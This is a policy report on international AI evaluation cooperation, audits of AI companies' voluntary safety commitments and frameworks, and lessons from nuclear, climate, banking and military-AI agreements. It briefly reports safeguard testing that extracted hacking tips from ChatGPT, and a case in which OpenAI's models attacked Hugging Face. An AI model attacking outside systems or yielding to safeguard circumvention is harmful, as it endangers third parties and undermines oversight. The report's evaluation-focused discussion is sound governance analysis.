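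### From exercises to written guidance

After Vancouver, the network turned to writing down what its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, lists eight areas of agreement. Several come from the exercises. Evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, which is the lesson of the SQuAD scores, read transcripts to catch faults in the test, and consider more than one language and culture.

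A fuller guidance document followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. It is intended for outside evaluators, who are not required to follow it. The guidance builds on an American document, and NIST had already said that the February consensus reflected much of its own centre's work. American influence on the text therefore seems strong, though Britain coordinated it and other members contributed.

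The guidance may already need updating. In the third exercise, doubling an agent's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The British institute warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and the agents of late 2026 are much more capable than those of mid-2025. Members plan to work on agents next.

### Access before release

Governments gain most from testing a model before release, when its developer can still fix it. They need the developer's consent unless a law requires it to allow testing. At Bletchley, ten companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but a dispute soon followed over whether they were doing so. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had not given the British institute access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that many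 were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures.

Clegg's explanation may have been partly an excuse, but it had some basis, because a company that gives its model to several institutes risks getting different scores, as the pilot later showed. The pledge was also vague, since "support" could mean anything from handing over an unreleased model to answering questions about a released one. Companies were slow to do what governments expected, but it is less clear that they broke a promise.

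Britain and the United States agreed that same month to run at least one joint safety test. In late 2024, their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These tests are the closest any two governments have come to what countries promised at the Bletchley summit.

The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, two and a half years after Bletchley. Under the new agreements, developers may hand over versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can then see capabilities that the safeguards would normally block, which matters because attackers may find a way round them. Meta, which took part in the Bletchley session,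 is not among the five companies.

These agreements depend on the government in power. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's directives. Executive Order 14409 has since created a separate route to early access, led by other agencies.

Britain has had the most visible results. In April 2026 its institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express. Its staff have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of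 ChatGPT. They report the gaps to each model's developer, which tries to fix them and reports back.

The Economist reported in February 2026 that the institute had found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone make biological weapons, and that the developer fixed them before launch. This is a concrete result, but it came from one well-funded national institute that began as a taskforce before any summit took place. Anthropic gave no network member outside Britain and the United States access to Mythos for safety testing.

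### Acting on a result

No member of the network has promised to act on a bad result. In the Paris exercise, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. The institutes named both models but did not reveal which got which score, so a ministry choosing a chatbot for its staff could not use the result to choose between them. Withholding this information probably made it easier for everyone to take part, because no company had reason to complain to its government.

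According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. None of the network's three exercises was tied to such a decision. The exercises dealt with agreeing on a method, which is a coordination problem, so they can't show whether the same governments would cooperate by delaying a profitable model because another country's institute had found it dangerous. The signatories of the Paris Call, who plan to draw on the network's work, would face that question as soon as a shared test found a model dangerous.

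If the British institute's findings on Mythos had been worse, it could have told Anthropic and warned ministers, but it could not have blocked the model, because Britain has no law on frontier models. The EU's AI Office belongs to the network and also enforces the AI Act, so it can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and require changes. If it fines a company over a failed test, the company's lawyers will probably challenge the test's parser, token limit and instructions to the model. It would then help the Commission if ten governments, including the company's own, had already accepted the testing method.

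## Audits of whether promises were kept

Since 2023, AI companies have promised to guard their models' weights, warn governments about dangers and follow their own safety rules. Testing a model cannot show whether its developer has kept these promises. Outside researchers have tried to check, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the first large set of promises, eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and red-team their own models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous behaviour. The White House did not set up any way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

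### Turning a promise into questions

One of the commitments mentions "protecting children". A company could claim to have kept that promise by removing abusive images from its services or by keeping young children away from its chatbot, and the text gives no way to decide whether either is enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, needed something they could mark, so they worked as follows:

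1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to a phrase copied from the text.
2. For each question they wrote down what evidence would earn a yes, and they tightened the wording when scorers disagreed.
3. They collected documents that each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.
4. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, which made 480 answers each. They agreed on 363, or about three in four, and the whole team settled the rest together.

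The promise to protect model weights became three questions. Anthropic's answers show how the marking worked:

| Question | What earns a yes | What Anthropic had published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company keep weights in a secure environment? | Controls specific to the weights, not just good cloud security | A description of such controls, including some that need two people to act together | 1 |
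| Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? | A programme that covers its models or AI services | A mention of an insider risk programme in its safety framework | 1 |
| Does it give access to the weights only to staff who need it? | A limit on access to the weights, not just to data or code | A description of access management tools that does not mention the weights | 0 |

Anthropic scored two out of three, or 67 per cent. It may well have kept the third part of the promise too, since it would be odd for a company with two-person controls to let all its staff copy the weights. The zero for that part means only that its documents did not show this.

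### What the White House scores showed

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 yeses out of 30, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight promises varied even more:

| Promise | Questions | Average score | What moved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 4 | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks |
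| Reporting what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% | Every company describes its models' capabilities |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered all the dangers in the text |
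| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company had done enough to help citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The last row has two averages because Wang and colleagues give both. The averages differ because Palantir, an American data company, scores zero for weight security in one part of the paper and full marks in another. With only 16 companies, that one score changes the average by six points. Weight security is the weakest area by either average.

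The scoring rules also affect the top of the table. Anthropic got four points for marking image and audio content, although it makes no models that produce any. Without those questions it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent instead of 80. The scoring was also generous to Meta, which earned the point on protecting children for its partnership with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms stops it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues question whether promises this vague mean anything.

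### Why a low score may not be a broken promise

Only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publishing anything, so a company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing could have scored zero on weight security. In the complete set of scores, 11 of the 48 answers on weight security are yes. The other 37 are consistent with anything from strict security to none.

Companies sometimes have good reasons not to disclose information. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief, and a company may have no right to publish what it has told a government. But for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn a yes, so some disclosure seems possible without much danger.

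The yeses also depend on trust, because the researchers could not inspect anything inside the companies. They did reject some claims. Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, but the researchers gave that point only for sharing beyond what is already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws without saying that they covered its AI systems. In 2024, reporters for MIT Technology Review instead asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Asking companies directly can reveal unpublished work, but each company still chooses what to say. The reporters reached broadly similar conclusions, finding more evidence of red-teaming and marking than of information sharing.

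Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the two extra months explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did. Inflection's result fits that suspicion, since it also signed in July but scored only 37 per cent. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, and had the six highest scores. Such companies might have scored well without signing, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised about treaties.

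The study also does not measure how much the promises changed companies' behavior, because nobody scored the same companies on the same questions in June 2023, or scored similar companies that never signed.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The companies' promise at the Seoul summit of May 2024 was easier to check because it called for a document by a set date. Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

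Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They were to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

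Several companies published their policies in the week of the deadline, just as seven companies had released policies shortly before Bletchley. The timing suggests that the summits had some effect, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies dated from 2023.

| Who counted, and when | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, a watchdog group, February 2025 | 16 | 6 complied, 4 partly complied, 6 did not |
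| METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, March 2025 | 20 | 11 had a framework, 2 had published something else, 7 had nothing |
| METR, December 2025 | 20 | 12 had a framework, 2 had published something else, 6 had nothing |

The first row comes from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) names Meta, Mistral AI and xAI among the companies that fell short on at least one part of the promise.

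In the December version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its running list of these documents, METR notes that IBM had summarised its existing governance and that Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues accept neither as a safety framework, so they count eight of the 20 signatories as having broken their promise. Accepting both would lower the count to six.

Of the companies that had published nothing by March, only Nvidia had done so by December. Companies that missed the deadline had little reason to hurry, since the Paris summit was over and its statement did not mention them.

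None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had published a framework. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024 that covers testing before release and throughout a model's life. China already requires a security assessment before the launch of many public services, so part of this promise added little. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, in which three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

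### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can comply with the Seoul promise by publishing a very weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all 12 published frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept, for instance as a sum of money for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons. Outsiders can then see if the company later accepts more risk. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on setting such limits, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining them. The scorers also gave less credit for "we may consider pausing" than for "we will pause".

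Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because the standard is so high, since aviation had decades to develop its methods. They therefore also calculated that a company copying the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

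The scores come from SaferAI, a non-profit that helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 came third. The researchers disclose that help and publish their reasons for every score, so anyone can check whether they favoured G42.

They also graded only what the frameworks contain, not whether companies followed them. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A company with good safety practices but a thin framework could score lower than one with a detailed framework and weak practices.

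Companies' rankings depend on what an audit counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and other safety work, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

### Weaker pledges and longer documents

A company can also rewrite its framework. The most debated case is Anthropic's revision of February 2026, which dropped a commitment to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic cited collective action problems, which arise when one party's restraint achieves little unless others join in. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises too gradually to set off an alarm.

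The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Several companies' frameworks now let them relax their requirements if competitors do not follow similar ones. xAI removed specific capability thresholds that were in its draft framework, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds.

It can be reasonable for a company to make its restraint conditional on that of its rivals. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who keeps cooperating with a cheat loses. But players in that game can see what the others did, while here each company decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough. Four companies could all speed up, each citing the other three as the reason, without any of them breaking its own framework. On a plain reading, the Seoul text does not allow this, because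 it contains no exception for what competitors do.

The frameworks have also improved in some ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and Meta has added provisions on loss of control. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. The law probably accounts for much of the added length, because California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

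Frequent revisions make audits harder because an auditor has to decide which version of a policy a company should have been following on a given day. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five from 2026. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

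### The ratings of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index is the newest broad comparison of companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts chose how much weight to give each indicator and graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul | Framework published | Filed a Hiroshima report |
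|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | D− | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes | No | No |

Five of the seven companies that signed at Seoul have a framework, and neither of the two that did not sign has one. The companies' home country explains this pattern about as well as their signature does. Both non-signatories are Chinese, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that did sign, has no framework either.

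Mistral had still not published a framework two years after promising one. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, which includes a new set of safety promises.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. A panel of sceptics might have given higher grades. The facts in the last three columns would be harder to dispute, because anyone can check them.

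Changes in the grades since the previous edition are hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and for the first time xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire. xAI's poor record on harmful images probably mattered more than either, but the grades do not separate these causes.

Five companies did answer, and their replies contain information that published documents may not. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of incidents. A few weeks later, its models attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office anyway. So a missing policy is also weak evidence about what a company will do.

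### Reports to the G7 and scores for governments

In February 2025 the G7 added a way for companies to report how they apply its Hiroshima code of conduct. Developers answer a long questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

The Hiroshima scheme addresses one weakness of the White House commitments by having companies answer the same questions in public, so nobody has to search their websites. It also makes a company's failure to report a little more informative. Of the six companies in the index with headquarters in G7 countries, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had filed reports. Meta, Mistral and xAI had not, although their home governments helped to write the code. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are based outside the G7, so their failure to report means less. But filing is voluntary,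 and the reports show only what companies say they do.

Few groups audit governments' AI promises using a consistent method. The main exception is the G7 Research Group, which selects promises from each G7 summit, some of them on AI, and scores each member on what it did to keep them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The group converts the average score into a percentage, with −1 becoming 0 per cent and +1 becoming 100 per cent.

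At Évian, G7 leaders asked finance ministers to assess the economic effects of frontier models. If three of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) completed the work, four began it and one did nothing, the average score would be (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25 on a scale from −1 to +1, which converts to 62.5 per cent. With the yes-or-no marking of Wang and colleagues, the same conduct would score three out of eight, or 37.5 per cent. G7 and company scores can therefore be compared only if they use the same scale.

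Partial credit makes sense for government promises, since most take years to carry out, but it also rewards governments for making a start. A government can get half marks for announcing a programme it later abandons, and full marks for one it had planned before the summit. The AI summits do not have even this kind of scoring.

### The companies' side

Mistral argues in its defence that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that customers can download its models and add their own choice of safety controls, and that public scrutiny of such models checks the power of a few firms that decide in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, such as those on safeguards that the developer must run. But publishing model weights did not stop Meta, which had released those of its Llama models, from writing a safety framework, and Mistral had agreed at Seoul to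 write one too.

Companies can also reasonably complain that some promises did not fit them. The White House asked firms that develop few or no models to protect model weights the same way as other firms, and researchers then gave those firms zeros. The text was vague enough for people to disagree in good faith, and the two scorers disagreed on one answer in four. The promise made at Bletchley to support testing was vague too.

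The strongest defence of leaving companies discretion is that nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do next year, so a company that commits to precise measures may have to break its word or do something useless. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical for this reason. But it also lets a company decide that a pause is not needed just when pausing would be most expensive. They found that most frameworks do not make clear who has the final say, and that only Anthropic's had a post resembling an executive in charge of risk.

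Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about threats and weaknesses, and in February 2026 the Forum reported that they had done so. It did not identify the companies or the threats, according to the Future of Life Institute. Secrecy may be necessary because publishing a weakness invites attacks, but an official with security clearance could still confirm that the exchanges took place.

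### Writing promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that each promise state its goal and the evidence that would show success. Promises should also fit the company's role, so that only companies that have model weights promise to protect them. Finally, the public should have a way to verify each promise, such as a report from each company six months after signing. The White House's 2024 commitments on sexual abuse imagery partly followed this approach, with different tasks for Meta and Microsoft suited to their platforms. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its promises and what it has done about each.

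The 2023 text on weights includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". A version that follows the three recommendations might read, "By 30 June, each signatory that trains its own models will publish the number of people who can copy the weights of its most capable model, and an outside auditor will confirm it." The public could then see whether the number was 20 or 2,000 and whether it had risen since the last report, while a thief would learn little from it.

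The auditor matters because every study described here had to rely on what the companies said. The White House Accord's auditors may not help the public much, since they report to the companies' boards.

Wang and colleagues also want companies to clarify how their conduct differs from what they would have done without signing. This is easiest to ask on the day they sign, when each company could write down what it already does about every promise. An auditor could then compare that record with the company's conduct a year later. Some companies would probably resist, because an honest answer might reveal that they were promising nothing new.

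## How non-binding agreements have fared in other fields

Audits cannot show how much AI companies' promises changed their conduct, but the evidence on some older agreements is better. Governments have made non-binding promises about nuclear material, bank capital and greenhouse gases for long enough that researchers can see what followed and sometimes estimate what would have happened without the promises.

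### What studies of treaties have found

Most of the statistical work concerns binding treaties. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched about 24,000 records, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and could pool the results of 82. To compare studies on subjects as different as child labour and trade, they converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is.

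*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for governments by two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction. It reports no such effects for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

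Among treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If binding treaties without penalties rarely work, a summit declaration with neither legal force nor penalties looks unlikely to do better. The finding is also evidence against the managerial school, which relies on transparency to secure compliance. But governments may accept penalties mainly in agreements they already want to succeed, so their commitment, rather than enforcement, may explain the better results.

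Two other results are more favorable to summits. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which suggests that negotiating and promising in public can matter more than the legal duty. Treaties from smaller forums also seemed to do better than those from larger ones, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

No synthesis on this scale appears to exist for non-binding agreements, partly because many are hard to find. Bradley and colleagues had to send freedom-of-information requests to more than 20 federal agencies to build databases of more than 3,000 American agreements. They classified the texts but did not measure the agreements' effects.

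Their interviews with officials show why a simple comparison of binding and non-binding agreements would be misleading. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said the agency prefers non-binding agreements partly because it might lose the funding to carry them out. One at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission preferred binding agreements for sharing information, because they put more emphasis on the commitment. If agencies choose non-binding agreements when they are less sure they can deliver, those agreements will have a worse record even if the legal form makes no difference.

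### How researchers build a comparison group

To estimate a treaty's counterfactual effect, researchers first have to construct a comparison. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, did so for a binding treaty that 181 countries have ratified or joined. In simplified form, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took the number of cigarettes smoked per adult in 71 countries for each year from 1970 to 2015.
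2. They chose 2003, when governments adopted the treaty, as the date from which it should have made a difference.
3. They extended the trend from before 2003 into later years, as a stand-in for a world without the treaty.
4. They tested whether actual smoking departed from that trend.
5. They repeated the test with other dates, such as the year each country became legally bound, and with a second stand-in, a forecast based on each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry.

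Suppose that adults smoked 1,500 cigarettes each in 2003 and that the figure had been falling by 20 a year. If that trend had continued, the figure for 2013 would be 1,300. If the actual figure is also 1,300, smoking has fallen by 200 cigarettes per adult since the treaty, but none of that fall can be attributed to the treaty.

Cigarette consumption went on falling worldwide, but no faster than before. In rich and European countries it fell by over 1,000 cigarettes per adult more than forecast, while in Asian and in low- and middle-income countries it was over 500 cigarettes per adult higher than forecast. One possibility raised in the study is that strict rules in one country push companies towards countries with fewer rules. AI developers could respond to uneven regulation in the same way.

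This method depends on the old trend continuing, and some researchers prefer to compare countries that joined an agreement with countries that did not. That comparison is prone to selection bias because countries choose whether to join. Political scientists debated this problem over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Jana von Stein argued that countries accepting the article already differed from the others in ways the available data do not fully capture. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract countries that were already likely to comply and still constrain them afterwards.

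Both methods are hard to apply to AI summits. No yearly data series on AI safety goes back decades, and nearly every country with a frontier developer signed the Bletchley Declaration, leaving almost no comparable countries that did not sign.

### The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

The closest precedent for the AI summits is a series of summits that President Obama started to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders from more than 50 countries met in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again. Besides agreeing on a joint communiqué, each leader was expected to bring a "house gift", a specific step that their country would take. Ukraine, for example, promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, by 2012. From the second summit onwards, groups of countries also offered joint promises called "gift baskets".

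Nobody inspected the results of the nuclear security summits. Governments rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 Seoul summit, but over 90 per cent of them published progress reports there and at The Hague, according to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016). Outside groups used these reports to track the promises and found that by 2012 countries had kept more than 90 per cent of their 2010 "house gifts", the voluntary commitments each country made at the summit.

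Counts of the promises made at the Nuclear Security Summits vary. In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018) found more than 935 over the whole series, while the Obama administration (2016) reported about 260 and said three-quarters of them were complete. Estimates of the uranium and plutonium removed also differ. Cann and colleagues put the total at 1,500 kilograms, and the UK government (2016) put it at almost 3,000.

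The number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material, a firmer measure, fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015. Ukraine gave up its material two years before Russia seized Crimea, so there was no weapons-usable uranium to steal during the fighting. Ratifications of an amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material also rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, which brought the amendment into force.

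Sources disagree about how much of this would have happened without the summits. The White House argued in a fact sheet, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, that the steps would almost certainly not all have happened without the pressure of a leaders' meeting. New Paradigms Forum's *Looking Ahead to the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit* warns against giving the first summit too much credit, because the United States had been removing such uranium from other countries for years. The number of countries holding the material had already fallen from more than 50 before the summits began.

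The nuclear security summits probably sped up removals that Washington already wanted and was willing to help with. The 2010 summit set a goal of securing all vulnerable material within four years. Seven countries gave up their stocks between 2012 and 2014, but only one did so in the next two years, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*. AI companies that published safety policies just before the Bletchley and Paris summits responded to a deadline in much the same way.

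Progress then faded. Twenty-two countries had weapons-usable material by 2018, and 22 still do in 2026, partly because the remaining countries include those that want it for weapons. But Neakrase (2020), of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that scores countries on nuclear security, also found that security rules improved more slowly after the summits ended. NTI (2026) reports a steep decline in nuclear security in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. The American score fell ten points to 66 out of 100, the largest drop NTI has recorded for any country, and the Russian score fell seven points to 47. According to SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), Russia has produced about 4,000 kilograms of new material since 2023. That is more than the highest estimate of what the summits removed, although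 material under guard in a weapons state poses a different risk from uranium in a university reactor.

### The climate agreement's national pledges

Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and is supposed to offer a stronger one every five years. The Obama administration insisted that these targets be non-binding. As Bradley and colleagues explain, the article on emissions therefore says that rich countries "should" set economy-wide targets, where a binding text would say "shall". This let the president join without asking Congress, and he used existing laws to issue the regulations he needed.

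The climate agreement involves more checking than the nuclear summits did. Countries must report their emissions and their progress, and experts review the reports, but nobody can penalise a country for missing its target. In the laboratory version of pledge and review, students raised their pledges far more than their contributions, and there is a similar gap between governments' pledges and their policies. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments kept all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under the policies they had in place. Global emissions rose again in 2024.

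The same agency projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming when governments adopted the agreement, so the outlook has improved. The agreement is not the only cause, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also became much cheaper. Their prices were already falling well before 2015, although national targets gave manufacturers a larger market and probably sped up the fall.

Fewer than one in ten countries in the Paris Agreement submitted new climate targets by the February 2025 deadline. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. A president can join it without Congress's approval, so the next president can withdraw the same way.

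### Bank capital

In 1988 a committee of central bankers and regulators from about a dozen rich countries, meeting in Basel, agreed that by the end of 1992 international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before its depositors lose anything.

The Basel text does not bind governments, but regulators wrote its 8 per cent rule into national regulations. Bradley and colleagues cite the text as a non-binding agreement that became the basis of binding ones. National supervisors inspect banks and can restrict those that fall short. Since 2012 the committee has graded its members on whether their rules match the agreed text. It graded the EU "materially non-compliant" in 2014, but the EU has kept its lenient treatment of some derivatives.

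A working group of the committee found in 1999 that the average capital ratio at large banks in the member countries had risen after the agreement, from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. The group could not cleanly separate the effect of the rules from that of pressure from investors, who also prefer well-capitalised banks.

The agreement carried an unwritten penalty. American and British regulators had settled on a common standard in 1987, and foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York and London had reason to fear exclusion. This gave Japan and the other members good reason to accept a shared rule.

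Meeting the minimum capital requirement did not always make banks safe. Banks learned to hold assets that the formula for measuring risk treated as safer than they were, or to move risks off their books. Lehman Brothers reported capital well above the minimum a few days before it collapsed in September 2008. Training-compute thresholds for AI models have a similar weakness.

Basel is the most successful of these cases, but some of its success may come from its subject rather than from how the committee designed it. It is a financial agreement, and trade and finance were the fields where Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties worked.

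### Summits on military AI

Most governments at the civilian AI summits have left weapons out of the discussion. A separate series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers them.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Over 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Over 60 | Yes | No |
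| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reports that 85 countries attended the summit in A Coruña. The summit's text contains 20 principles, which affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, testing and training. Governments would share information about their oversight "where consistent with national security", which leaves each one to decide what to share. The principles set no targets, and no body checks whether armies follow them. Outsiders can count how many countries signed, but they have little evidence that armed forces have changed their behaviour.

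Even the number of signatories has fallen. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, counted 40 three weeks after the summit, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. Ukraine and Pakistan have signed, but Russia, India and Israel have not. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS considers it unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

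The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration later that February, so they were willing to sign a text on AI provided it dealt with voluntary projects and did not cover how they fight.

### The conditions that recur

These cases differ in subject and size, so no single feature explains which of them worked. Five conditions do come up repeatedly.

| | Nuclear summits | Climate pledges | Bank capital | Military AI |
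|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable promises | Often: material removed, treaties ratified | Yes, but each country picks its own target | Yes: 8 per cent | No |
| Regular review | Every two years, by self-report | Yes, with expert review | National supervisors, then grades from the committee | No |
| Standing secretariat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Domestic law that takes up the text | In part: nearly three dozen states updated their laws | In some countries | In all member countries | Little sign of it |
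| Few decisive actors | Yes, for removals | Partly: a few large emitters | Yes, at the start | Yes, but the two largest did not sign in 2026 |

AI only partly meets the condition that promises be measurable. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework or named the auditor that the White House Accord requires. The summit declarations contain almost no promises that can be checked this way, and frontier AI has no accepted measure comparable to a kilogram of uranium or a capital ratio. The thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul might have provided such a measure.

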